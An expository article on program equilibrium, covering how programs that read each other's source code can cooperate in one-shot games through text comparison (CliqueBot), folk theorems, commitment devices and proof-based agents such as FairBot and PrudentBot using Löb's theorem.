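# Program Equilibrium and Reflective Oracles: How Players That Are Programs Can Predict Each Other and Cooperate

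## Games played by programs that can read each other

Program equilibrium is a game theory concept for games in which each player submits a computer program that chooses an action after receiving the other programs' source code as input. Economists and computer scientists have studied such games since the 1980s, mostly because they change the predicted outcome of the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Ordinary game theory predicts that both players defect, although both would do better by cooperating. Programs that can read each other can cooperate, and neither player gains by submitting a different program. One difficulty in writing such programs is that each may be trying to compute the other's action. Much of the theory consists of ways to avoid this circularity. One approach uses reflective oracles, which are hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that themselves consult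 the device.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D), without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Row plays C** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row plays D** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Row gets one more by defecting in either case, so D strictly dominates C for Row, and by symmetry the same holds for Column.

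Randomising does not help. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions. Suppose Column cooperates with probability q. Row then expects 3q from cooperating and 4q + (1 − q) = 3q + 1 from defecting. Defecting is still better by exactly one, so a Row player who cooperates with probability p expects p less than one who always defects. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for every player such that nobody could gain by changing only their own. The only Nash equilibrium of this game is (D, D), even when mixed strategies are allowed.

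An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome is better for some player and worse for none. Mutual defection is not Pareto-optimal, since both players prefer (C, C). The other three outcomes are Pareto-optimal. For example, any move away from (C, D) or (D, C) makes the lone defector worse off.

*Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard, 1988) starts from Anatol Rapoport's 1966 argument that rational players should cooperate. Rapoport argued that two perfectly rational players in identical positions will reach the same decision, so only (C, C) and (D, D) can happen, and each player should pick C. Howard found the argument odd and chose not to discuss the free will and backwards causation it seems to involve. The paper replaces the people with programs and drops the assumption that they are rational. A program can then check whether the other player is like itself, because this is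 now a question about two pieces of text.

### The program game

Take any ordinary game as the base game. In the corresponding program game, player 1 submits a program p1 and player 2 submits a program p2. The first program runs with the text of p2 as its input and outputs an action, p1(p2). The second runs with the text of p1 as its input and outputs p2(p1). Player i then receives

u_i(p1(p2), p2(p1)),

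where u_i is that player's payoff function in the base game. With more than two players, each program receives the texts of all the others. If the programs flip coins, the payoffs are expected payoffs.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, introduced the name and the definition that later work uses. A pair (p1, p2) is a program equilibrium if, for every program p1′ that player 1 could have submitted instead,

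u_1(p1′(p2), p2(p1′)) ≤ u_1(p1(p2), p2(p1)),

and the matching condition holds for player 2. In other words, it is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the moves are programs. Tennenholtz's illustration is two programmers who share a computer. Each one's program decides whether to open some private disk space to public use, and each programmer would most like to use the other's space while keeping their own closed.

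The replacement program p1′ appears twice on the left of the inequality, and its second appearance makes program games unusual. A player who deviates in the base game changes only their own action. In the program game, deviating also changes the input to the opponent's program, and so possibly the opponent's action. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) accordingly treat programs as commitment devices, along with company bylaws, constitutions and the weights of AI models. The players still submit their programs simultaneously, without first seeing each other's code. Only the programs read each other, and each runs as written even if its author would by then prefer a different action.

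Although the action D still dominates the action C, DefectBot, the program that always defects, does not dominate the other programs. Against CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates, DefectBot earns 4, the highest payoff in the table. But against a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, DefectBot earns 1, while a copy earns 3.

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If one player submits DefectBot, the other faces D whatever they submit, so they can get at most 1, and submitting DefectBot gets them that. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that every Nash equilibrium of the base game in which nobody randomises is also an equilibrium of the program game, with each player submitting a program that always plays their equilibrium action. Access to source code therefore adds equilibria without removing these. A theorem that some pair of programs cooperates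 in equilibrium shows that cooperation is sustainable, but not that players will arrive at it.

*Observable Strategies* (Wärneryd, 2009) shows that no game exists in which players observe each other's strategies and may condition on them in any way they like. Suppose S were the set of all strategies. A strategy says what to do against each possible opposing strategy, so it is a function from S to actions, and S would have to contain every such function. Now define a new strategy that, against each s in S, plays something other than what s plays against itself. The new strategy differs from each s in how it plays against s, so it is not in S, which contradicts the assumption that S contains every strategy. Restricting players to programs avoids the contradiction, because most functions from programs to actions cannot be computed by any program.

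It is still easy to write the troublesome strategy as a program. The program runs its input on the input's own text and then outputs the opposite action. Given its own text, it has to run itself on itself before it can answer, so it never finishes.

### Referring to one's own text

Several of the programs in this literature compare the opponent's code with their own, or determine what the opponent does when it faces them, so they need access to their own text. A program cannot contain a complete quotation of itself, because the program would have to be longer than the quotation. Howard solves this by writing the instructions twice, once as instructions and once as quoted data. If the instructions are T, the full program is T followed by T in quotation marks. T checks that the opponent's program begins with the quoted text and that the rest of it is the same text in quotation marks, so only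 an exact copy passes. Howard printed a working version in BASIC that has 37 lines: 18 of instructions, 18 that repeat those instructions as data, and an END statement.

A quine is a program that reproduces its own text. The existence of quines follows from Kleene's second recursion theorem: for any computable function h(x, y), there is a program e whose output on every input y is h(e, y). One can therefore write a program as if it received its own text as an extra input, and an ordinary program with the same behaviour will exist. Nakayama, in *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses the theorem to construct a self-recognising player in a couple of lines, by letting h(x, y) be C when x = y and D otherwise. Many papers instead give each program its own source code directly. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program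 Equilibria*, points out that this is only a convenience, because quining gives the same results.

### Programs that do not halt

A game needs an action from every player, but a program may run forever without producing one. No general procedure can detect this in advance, so each version of the program game needs a convention for handling such programs.

Tennenholtz uses a programming language without loops, so every program halts, and gives a terrible payoff to anyone who submits a faulty program. Howard limits the running time or the number of steps. Duclaux and colleagues admit only sets of programs that all halt against one another. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) leaves payoffs undefined when programs fail to halt, and counts a deviation only if all the programs still halt with probability 1. Rubinstein (1998), in the chapter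 *Computability Constraints in Games*, instead assigns each player a default action, and Oesterheld suggests D as the default for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Rubinstein gives an example in which the choice of default, the action assigned to a player whose program never halts, determines whether any program can give a best reply to every opponent. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players get 2 and 1 if both choose a, 1 and 2 if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. Suppose a program runs the opponent on the program's own text and copies the result. If the default is b for both players, this program gives a best reply to every opponent. Either the simulation finishes and the actions match, or it never finishes, in which case neither program halts and both players are assigned b. If the two defaults differ, no program can give a best reply to every opponent, even though the payoffs are unchanged.

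### Why programs cannot simply predict each other

An obvious strategy for a program in this setting is to run the opponent's code and respond to its output. This works against DefectBot, which always defects, but if the opponent uses the same strategy, the two programs simulate each other forever and neither chooses a move.

Two programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, p1 and p2, might each consist of the instruction "run the opponent on my text and copy its action". To compute p1(p2), the computer must first compute p2(p1), which in turn requires computing p1(p2). The calls never end, so neither program returns an action, however fast the machine is. Yet two outcomes would be consistent with the instruction, since each program would be copying the other correctly if both cooperated or if both defected.

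In Matching Pennies, each player picks heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers what happens if both players are deterministic programs that predict each other perfectly and respond in their own interest. Suppose the first program outputs heads. The second predicts this and outputs tails. The first predicts that and outputs tails, contradicting its original choice. Starting from tails leads to the same contradiction. This is worse than a computation that never ends, because no pair of definite actions meets these conditions. Classical game theory solves the problem with mixed strategies, in which each player chooses heads half the time. Deterministic programs can't randomize, and letting them flip coins still leaves open how each would compute the other's probabilities.

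Ken Binmore had made the general point decades earlier, in *Modeling Rational Players* (1987). He imagined that play begins with the players exchanging Gödel numbers, which encode the full text of their programs. A universal machine, which can run any program it receives, can then predict what the other machines will do. But Binmore argued that it cannot predict them perfectly and "simultaneously participate in the action of the game". On this view, perfect rationality, in the sense of always foreseeing what the opponent will do, is unattainable even with unlimited computing time.

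Rubinstein describes a program that no opponent can correctly predict. It runs any opponent designed to predict it, using its own text as the input, and then outputs something other than the prediction. The opponent is therefore either wrong or never finishes. One-way prediction is still possible. Howard imagines programs that simulate their opponent for N steps, copy its action if it has finished by then, and defect otherwise. A program with a larger N can predict one with a smaller N, but none can predict all the others.

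### The ways out

In an unpublished 1984 paper, R. Preston McAfee gave the first positive result, showing that conditional cooperation is possible in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma because a program can recognise its own copies. Howard found the same result independently and learned of McAfee's paper only as his own 1988 article was going to press. Rubinstein set the idea in a "machine game" in a 1998 book chapter, and Tennenholtz rediscovered it in 2004. Binmore, whose exchange of Gödel numbers frames much of this work, rejected cooperation in the dilemma as irrational, as Barasz, Christiano and colleagues note in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014).

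The self-recognising program avoids the regress by comparing its opponent's text with its own, without predicting what the opponent will do. Barasz and colleagues' programs search for a proof that the opponent cooperates, which does not require running the opponent. Cooper and colleagues' programs do run their opponents, but at each level there is a small probability that the program stops simulating and outputs an action, so the chain of simulations ends.

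All of these approaches use ordinary computers. Fallenstein and colleagues instead give every program access to an oracle, a device that answers questions no program could settle alone. The standard oracle, which determines whether an ordinary program halts, lets a machine predict ordinary programs but cannot in general predict opponents that also use the oracle. Predicting them requires an oracle that gives consistent answers about machines that consult that same oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues obtain one by allowing some of its answers to be random.

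## Programs that cooperate only with exact copies

CliqueBot is the recent name for McAfee's self-recognising program, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself:

```
CliqueBot(opponent's text):
    if opponent's text = my text:
        play C
    else:
        play D
```

When two CliqueBots meet, the texts match, both programs play C, and each player earns 3. If one player submits a different program, the texts no longer match, so the remaining CliqueBot plays D, and the deviating player earns 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. Any deviation therefore lowers that player's payoff by at least 2, so the pair (CliqueBot, CliqueBot) is a program equilibrium.

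A more sophisticated program cannot get CliqueBot to cooperate by simulating it or proving theorems about it, because CliqueBot's action depends only on whether the two texts are identical. Submitting CliqueBot is also safe. It never earns less than 1, because it cooperates only with a copy of itself, which cooperates in return.

### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

The name "folk theorem" comes from repeated games, where players can sustain many outcomes by threatening to punish deviations in later rounds. A one-shot game has no later rounds, but programs that compare texts can still punish a deviation because they detect it before anyone acts. Tennenholtz used this to prove a folk theorem for program games.

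The theorem places two conditions on a list of payoffs, one for each player. The list is feasible if the players can obtain it in expectation by each choosing a mixed strategy and randomising independently of the others. It is individually rational if every player i gets at least their threat point,

v_i = min over s_−i of max over a_i of u_i(a_i, s_−i).

Here the other players choose mixed strategies s_−i to minimize player i's payoff, given that player i replies with the best action a_i. In the Prisoner's Dilemma both threat points are 1, because an opponent who always defects limits a player to 1, and defecting guarantees a player at least 1.

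The theorem states that a list of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if it is feasible and individually rational. It concerns equilibria in which each player submits one definite program, which may randomise over actions.

Every such list can arise. Let s_1, …, s_n be mixed strategies that produce it. All the players submit the same text, which contains these strategies and, for each player j, the strategies with which the others can hold j to v_j. If all the texts match, player i's copy plays s_i. If only player j's text differs, the other copies play their punishment strategies against j, who then gets at most v_j and so gains nothing by deviating. Identical texts can play different roles because Tennenholtz's language gives each program a variable holding the number of the player who submitted it.

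Tennenholtz states the converse without a separate proof, but it follows from a short argument. Once the players have submitted their texts, each program outputs a mixed strategy and the programs randomise independently, so the payoffs are feasible. Suppose that player i gets less than v_i. Programs in Tennenholtz's language can test whether texts are equal but cannot analyse them further, so the other programs respond the same way to every text that matches none of theirs. Player i could submit such a text, have it play a best reply to that response, and get at least v_i, so the original programs were not in equilibrium.

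With two players, the converse holds in richer languages too. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, each player has a mixed strategy that guarantees at least v_i whatever the opponent does, and can submit a program that always plays it.

### An unequal equilibrium

Suppose player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates with probability 2/3. Player 1 expects (2/3)·3 + (1/3)·0 = 2, and player 2 expects (2/3)·3 + (1/3)·4 = 10/3. Both payoffs exceed 1, so the theorem applies. Each player submits this text:

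```
if the other player's text ≠ my text:
    play D
else if I am player 1:
    play C
else:
    play C with probability 2/3, and D otherwise
```

If player 2's behaviour stayed the same, player 1 could raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. Player 2 could get 4 by always defecting against a player who always cooperates. But to defect, either player would have to submit a different text, and the other program would then play D, leaving the deviator with at most 1.

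The split can be more unequal still. If player 1 cooperates with probability p and player 2 with probability q, their payoffs are

u_1 = 1 − p + 3q and u_2 = 1 − q + 3p.

With p = 1, player 2's probability of cooperating can be as low as 1/3. At 1/3, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 11/3. Below 1/3, player 1 would do better by submitting DefectBot. The set of equilibrium payoffs is a quadrilateral with corners (1, 1), (11/3, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 11/3).

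The theorem assumes exact probabilities. Tennenholtz notes that a real machine stores them with limited precision, so it would have to round a probability such as 2/3, which has an infinite binary expansion. The rounding would change the payoffs slightly, but this equilibrium would survive because both players' payoffs are well above 1.

### Correlated play and commitment devices

Tennenholtz's players randomise independently. This costs them nothing in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because each player's payoff is a sum of one term that depends on their own action and another that depends on the opponent's. Correlating the actions cannot produce any new expected payoffs. In other games it can, as in this example from Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*:

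| | Column fights | Column relinquishes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Row fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Row relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

The players would like exactly one of them to fight. If they randomise independently, the best equal payoffs are 3⅛ each, which they get when each fights with probability 5/8. A shared coin flip that decides who fights would give them 5 each.

Kalai and colleagues obtain this result with commitment devices, which can be programs, contracts, newspaper advertisements or lawyers acting for a client. A device selects an action in response to the opponent's device rather than the opponent's action, because commitments that respond to actions can be impossible to fulfil together. If two retailers each promise to undercut the other's price by $50, they cannot both keep their promises. Using a device is also voluntary. A player may instead choose an action in the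 base game, and the opponent's device cannot react to which action they chose.

Their theorem covers every finite two-player game. For each game, they construct one set of devices whose equilibria yield every individually rational pair of payoffs that the players could obtain with correlated actions. The devices are deterministic, but the players may choose at random which device to submit.

The proof relies on a joint lottery. Each player submits a joint plan, a fallback action, and a number between 0 and 1. If the plans match, the rule uses the fractional part of the two numbers' sum as the random draw for the plan. If one player picks a number uniformly at random, this fractional part is uniform whatever the other picks, so the other player can't bias the lottery. If the plans differ, both players take their fallback actions. In equilibrium, each player draws the fallback action from the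 strategy that minimizes the highest expected payoff the other player can get.

In the example, the plan might have Row fight if the remainder is below 1/2 and Column fight otherwise. If a player submits a different plan, the opponent fights, and that player gets at most 2 instead of 5.

Unlike these devices, Tennenholtz's programs can output mixed strategies. They still reach fewer payoffs, because Tennenholtz considers only equilibria in which nobody randomises over programs.

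The construction uses infinitely many devices. Kalai and colleagues show that a finite set of devices can approximate the result. They also show that, for games with rational payoffs, a finite set can cover every case exactly only if the feasible and individually rational payoffs form a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these payoffs form a quadrilateral that is not such a rectangle.

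Later work extends the approach to players with private information. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) proves a corresponding theorem for commitments that players make after learning their information. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* adds devices that can disclose that information conditionally.

### General programs and the cost of computing

*Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) allows arbitrary programs, including those with loops, which Tennenholtz bans. If a player's program takes t steps, their payoff is multiplied by δ^t, where δ is slightly below 1. A player whose program never halts gets 0. If the opponent's program halts, the opponent gets the highest payoff its action could have earned, so nobody can hurt an opponent by submitting a program that runs forever.

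Cooperation between CliqueBots survives this change if comparing the texts is fast enough. If the comparison takes t steps, each player earns 3δ^t, while a deviator earns at most 1. With Fortnow's suggested δ of about 1 − 10⁻¹², cooperation remains worthwhile for up to about 1.1 trillion steps.

Fortnow's folk theorem applies to finite two-player games with no negative payoffs. It uses a joint lottery like that of Kalai and colleagues, in which the players randomise over deterministic programs. For any correlated play that gives both players at least a certain minimum, and any margin ε, there is a δ for which some equilibrium has payoffs within ε of that play's payoffs. Fortnow notes that the same technique would produce correlated play in Tennenholtz's model if players could randomise over programs there.

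The required minimum can be lower than Tennenholtz's threat point because Fortnow's programs choose a punishment after predicting the opponent's action. When the opponent's text is not the expected one, the program runs the opponent to find out which action it will take, then replies with the action that is worst for the opponent.

In Matching Pennies, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. In Tennenholtz's model, a player can flip a coin at the moment of play and guarantee an expected payoff of 1/2, so the only equilibrium payoffs are 1/2 each. In Fortnow's model, a deviator can randomise only before submitting a program. The punishing program reads the submitted program and always beats it, so the deviator gets 0. Even an arrangement where one player wins 90% of the time can therefore be an equilibrium.

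Fortnow also requires that each player could do better than their minimum in some outcome. Without this condition, a player may have no reason to spend time reading the opponent's program. In Fortnow's counterexample, one player can never get more than 1 and can secure 1 by playing a particular action immediately, so spending time comparing texts only reduces that player's payoff.

Reducing payoffs as programs run longer produces equilibria in some infinite games that otherwise have none. In one, each player names an integer, and the player with the larger integer wins $100, or they split the money if the integers are equal. This game has no Nash equilibrium, because against any strategy the opponent can almost always win by naming a large enough number. In Fortnow's equilibrium, both players submit the same program, which outputs 1 if the opponent's text matches its own and otherwise runs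 the opponent's program and outputs its number plus one. Each player then earns almost $50, and a player who switches to a different program earns nothing.

### Sensitivity to irrelevant differences

All of these constructions depend on the players submitting the same text, apart from details such as the lottery numbers. Howard had already noticed that adding a few spaces to his program would make it a different type of player, as van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013) recall in *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach*. Adding a comment or renaming a variable has the same effect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives an example in which two such programs, one in C++ and one in Python, defect against each other, and describes Fortnow's programs as similarly fragile.

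Cooper and colleagues imagine a second community that independently writes its own version, CliqueBot′. Each version cooperates within its own community but defects against the other version. If an opponent is equally likely to use any of k such versions, a player who submits one of them has an expected payoff of 3/k + (1 − 1/k) = 1 + 2/k. With ten versions this is 1.2, only slightly more than the 1 that DefectBot would earn. The players are still safe from exploitation, but they lose most of the benefit of cooperating.

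A list of acceptable texts does not solve the problem by itself. A program could cooperate with both CliqueBot and CliqueBot′, but its text would differ from theirs, so they would defect against it.

Nakayama generalises Howard's program to a "kinship-recognizing program", which cooperates with any program that is similar to it under some computable test. A test that ignores spaces and comments would avoid the most trivial mismatches, but programs in different languages could still fail it. A looser test would accept more programs, but if one of them defected, it would earn 4 against a cooperator.

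### Comparing programs by meaning

A more ambitious approach would compare what the programs do. Two programs are equivalent if they give the same output on every input, even if their texts differ. Van der Hoek and colleagues consider a program that cooperates whenever the opponent's program is equivalent to its own, but point out that no general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent.

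No procedure can decide whether any given program is equivalent to CliqueBot, even if every program in the game is certain to halt. Take any computation M, and let Q be a program that runs M for as many steps as there are characters in the opponent's text. If M finishes in that time, Q cooperates. Otherwise, Q does what CliqueBot would do on the same input. If M never finishes, Q is equivalent to CliqueBot. If M eventually finishes, Q cooperates with every sufficiently long program, which CliqueBot does not. A procedure that decided equivalence would therefore also determine whether M ever finishes, and no procedure can do that for every M.

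Players also don't need full equivalence, because player 1 cares only about how player 2's program acts in this encounter. Van der Hoek and colleagues therefore replace programs with decision trees, whose branches can depend on conditions such as "the other player cooperates". They call an outcome coherent if the condition for each player's action holds in that outcome. The wording of a condition no longer matters, so "the other player does not defect" works just as well.

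However, the submitted strategies may no longer determine the outcome. If both players cooperate exactly when the other does, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both coherent. If one player matches the other's action and the other does the opposite, no outcome is coherent. Van der Hoek and colleagues prove that there is exactly one coherent outcome whenever no choice depends on itself, either directly or through the other players' choices. But when each player's cooperation depends on the other's, each choice depends on itself through the other player's choice. Determining whether a coherent outcome exists is NP-complete in general, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

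The forum post *loebian cooperation version 2* describes a program that uses a proof checker to cooperate with similar enough implementations of the same algorithm, even if they differ in "coding style or comments". Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for their simulating programs when they share a source of randomness.

### Too many equilibria

The folk theorem also gives no reason to expect one equilibrium outcome over another. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it allows every payoff pair in the quadrilateral, including ones where one player gets 11/3 and the other gains nothing over mutual defection. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium.

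This makes the sensitivity to exact texts worse, because players may write the same kind of program but aim for different outcomes. Suppose player 1 submits CliqueBot, hoping for 3 each, while player 2 submits the program that would give them 2 and 10/3. Both players want to cooperate most of the time and prefer either arrangement to mutual defection. But the programs' texts differ, so both programs play D and each player gets 1.

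Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts. A sale goes through only if both sign the same contract. They are unlikely to do so without talking first, but even non-binding talk could let them settle on one. An earlier version of the work, *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2007), also suggests a default plan, such as the one that maximises the sum of payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that default would be mutual cooperation, but the players would still need to share the convention.

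Cooperation can be easier to select when players have fewer options. In another of Kalai and colleagues' examples, a divorcing couple face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each spouse may hire a tough lawyer, hire a flexible one, or act without a lawyer. Tough lawyers always defect, while flexible lawyers cooperate only with other flexible lawyers. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than either alternative and sometimes better, so each spouse has a reason to do it without knowing what the other will choose.

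CliqueBot has no such advantage when players can submit any program. An opponent could submit a program that cooperates only with DefectBot. Against that program, DefectBot earns 4 and CliqueBot earns 1. Whether CliqueBot is a good choice therefore depends on which programs a player expects to meet.

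## Programs that cooperate when they can prove the opponent will

Unlike CliqueBot, FairBot disregards the wording of the opponent's program and looks for a proof of what that program does:

```
FairBot(opponent's text):
    if Peano Arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot:
        play C
    else:
        play D
```

Peano Arithmetic (PA) is a standard system of axioms for the whole numbers. The idea comes from a 2010 post on the forum LessWrong. In an unpublished draft, Vladimir Slepnev first proved that two FairBots cooperate. Barasz and colleagues published the proof and built a wider theory of such programs.

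CooperateBot ignores its input, so a short proof shows that it will cooperate, and FairBot plays C. DefectBot never cooperates, so there is no proof that it does, and FairBot plays D.

When two FairBots play each other, each cooperates only if there is a proof that the other does. This seems as circular as two programs simulating each other, and mutual defection looks as consistent with the definition as mutual cooperation.

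Strictly speaking, FairBot is not a program, because no program can decide for every statement whether it has a proof. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues) therefore describes such players as consulting an oracle for provability. A version that searches only proofs up to a fixed length is an ordinary program, and it also cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough.

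### Peano Arithmetic and Löb's theorem

Any text can be coded as a number, and running a program amounts to a series of simple operations on such numbers. A claim like "program X outputs C when given the text of Y" is therefore a claim about numbers. If X does output C, PA can prove the claim with a proof that follows the run step by step.

A proof is also a finite text, which a machine can check line by line. "PA proves P" is then one more claim about numbers, and logicians write it □P. PA can reason about such claims using three facts:

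1. If PA proves P, then PA proves □P, because it can check the proof.
2. PA proves that □(P → Q) and □P together imply □Q, because joining the two proofs gives a proof of Q.
3. PA proves □P → □□P, which is the first fact stated within PA.

One might expect PA to prove □P → P as well: if P is provable, then P is true. But Löb's theorem, from 1955, shows that PA can do this only for statements it can prove anyway:

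If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

Let P be the false statement 0 = 1. Then □P → P means that PA never proves 0 = 1, i.e. that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA proved its own consistency, it would also prove 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents as a special case of Löb's.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that is provably equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Such a sentence exists for much the same reason that quines do. Suppose that PA proves □P → P. Then PA also proves each of these lines:

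1. L ↔ (□L → P), by the choice of L.
2. □L → □(□L → P), from line 1, since a proof of L yields a proof of anything L provably implies.
3. □L → (□□L → □P), from line 2 and the second fact.
4. □L → □□L, by the third fact.
5. □L → □P, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □L → P, from line 5 and the assumption that □P → P.
7. L, from lines 1 and 6.
8. □L, from line 7 and the first fact.
9. P, from lines 6 and 8.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

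Let A be the statement "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2", and let B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". Barasz and colleagues keep the two programs separate to make clear that the argument does not depend on their being identical. PA proves the following:

1. □B → A and □A → B. These follow from the programs' definitions: each cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B). This combines the two parts of line 1.
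3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). A proof that both cooperate contains a proof about each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 2 and 3.
5. A and B, from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

Line 5 is a theorem of PA, so there is a proof that each program cooperates. This proof meets each FairBot's condition, so both play C.

A similar argument for defection fails because FairBot defects when there is no proof, and PA cannot prove that no proof exists. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so if PA proved that even one statement was unprovable in PA, it would prove its own consistency.

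The outcome depends on which action each program tries to prove the other will take, regardless of the payoffs. Two programs that defect if they can prove the other defects, and cooperate otherwise, end up defecting. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, podcast host Daniel Filan compares this to setting up a self-fulfilling prophecy, which can be good or bad.

Löb's theorem is unnecessary if the program searches for a proof of a weaker statement. CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent") searches for a proof that if it cooperates, the opponent does too. Against an exact copy, the proof is trivial because the two halves of this statement are the same. Oesterheld shows that CIMCIC also cooperates with proof-based programs of other designs.

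A later post, *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, gives a shorter argument that works for groups of any size. Let E be the statement that everyone cooperates. Each player cooperates if PA proves □E → E, so PA proves □(□E → E) → E. Since E implies □E → E, a proof of E would give a proof of □E → E, and then everyone would cooperate. This reasoning is a proof in PA of □E → E, which is the proof each player looks for, so everyone cooperates. The argument takes about six lines of logic, compared with about 18 for one that includes a proof of Löb's theorem.

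### Why FairBot is never exploited

FairBot plays C only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates. If everything PA proves is true, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects, so it never gets the payoff of 0. Barasz and colleagues call a program with this property unexploitable. A player facing FairBot can therefore never get 4, and submitting FairBot gets them 3, so a pair of FairBots is a program equilibrium.

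This guarantee depends on the soundness of PA, meaning that PA proves only true statements. Few mathematicians doubt this, but a different proof system could fail the condition. For example, suppose a version of FairBot uses PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". An opponent could submit this program:

```
if PA proves 0 = 1:
    play C
else:
    play D
```

The opponent always defects, because PA does not prove 0 = 1. But with the false axiom, the modified FairBot can prove that the opponent cooperates, so it plays C and gets 0.

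### What FairBot needs from its opponent

Line 1 of the cooperation proof uses only the rules the two programs follow. Extra spaces, renamed variables and a different programming language make no difference, as long as PA can prove that each program follows its rule. The programs can even use different proof systems. According to Barasz and colleagues, both systems need only include a common system that can carry out the argument. So the modified FairBot with the false axiom would still cooperate with a FairBot that uses PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent", although the two axioms contradict each other.

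However, FairBot may defect against an opponent that cooperates. Consider the previous example with the actions swapped, so that the opponent plays D if PA proves 0 = 1 and C otherwise. This opponent always cooperates, but a proof of that would show that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove. FairBot therefore defects and gets 4, while the opponent gets 0.

Players who expect to meet FairBot therefore have a reason to write programs that are easy to analyse. A commenter on the post announcing Barasz and colleagues' paper pointed out that if FairBot also cooperated when it could prove neither that its opponent would cooperate nor that it would defect, players would write programs that defect but can't be proved to defect.

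In Filan's interview, Oesterheld asks which programs one can prove things about in practice. Filan replies that the theory seems meant to model players who have good beliefs about each other, whether or not those beliefs are proofs. He adds that it is unclear whether something like Löb's theorem holds when the beliefs need not be proofs.

FairBot also does not settle which outcome to aim for in games with several good ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is an obvious outcome to try to prove. Barasz and colleagues note that in other games, programs like FairBot face a coordination or bargaining problem, because each player must still choose what to try to prove.

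### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 3, although it could get 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to take the extra point:

```
PrudentBot(opponent's text):
    if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot
       and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot:
        play C
    else:
        play D
```

PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. The DefectBot condition is meant to screen out opponents that cooperate no matter what.

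| Opponent | PrudentBot plays | Opponent plays | PrudentBot gets | FairBot would get |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FairBot | C | C | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | C | C | 3 | 3 |
| CooperateBot | D | C | 4 | 3 |
| DefectBot | D | D | 1 | 1 |

PrudentBot is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot, since it cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent will.

PrudentBot needs PA+1 when it faces FairBot, for example, because it must find a proof that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot does so unless PA proves that DefectBot cooperates. PA already proves that DefectBot defects, so it could prove the opposite only if it were inconsistent. "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is therefore equivalent to "PA is consistent", which PA cannot prove but PA+1 has as an axiom.

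If PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, it would defect against FairBot and against its own copies. When it uses PA+1 for the condition about DefectBot, FairBot meets that condition, and PA can verify this. PrudentBot then cooperates if PA proves that FairBot does, and FairBot cooperates if PA proves that PrudentBot does. This is the same circular dependence as between two FairBots, and Löb's theorem again implies that both cooperate.

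PrudentBot is more sensitive than FairBot to the opponent's proof system. A version of FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 cooperates with the ordinary FairBot, but PrudentBot defects against this version because showing that it defects against DefectBot would require proving that PA+1 is consistent. A PrudentBot that used PA+2, which adds that consistency as an axiom, would cooperate with it. Barasz and colleagues note that using a much stronger system to check that opponents defect against DefectBot lets PrudentBot cooperate with more of them without making it less safe.

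### Modal agents

FairBot and PrudentBot are what Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A modal agent decides what to do by checking whether certain statements are provable about how its opponent acts towards it or towards a fixed set of simpler modal agents. It may combine the results with "and", "or" and "not". PrudentBot, for instance, checks how its opponent acts towards DefectBot, a simpler agent.

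Modal agents respond only to behaviour, so if PA proves that two opponents always act alike, a modal agent treats them alike. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it distinguishes between its own text and a reworded version.

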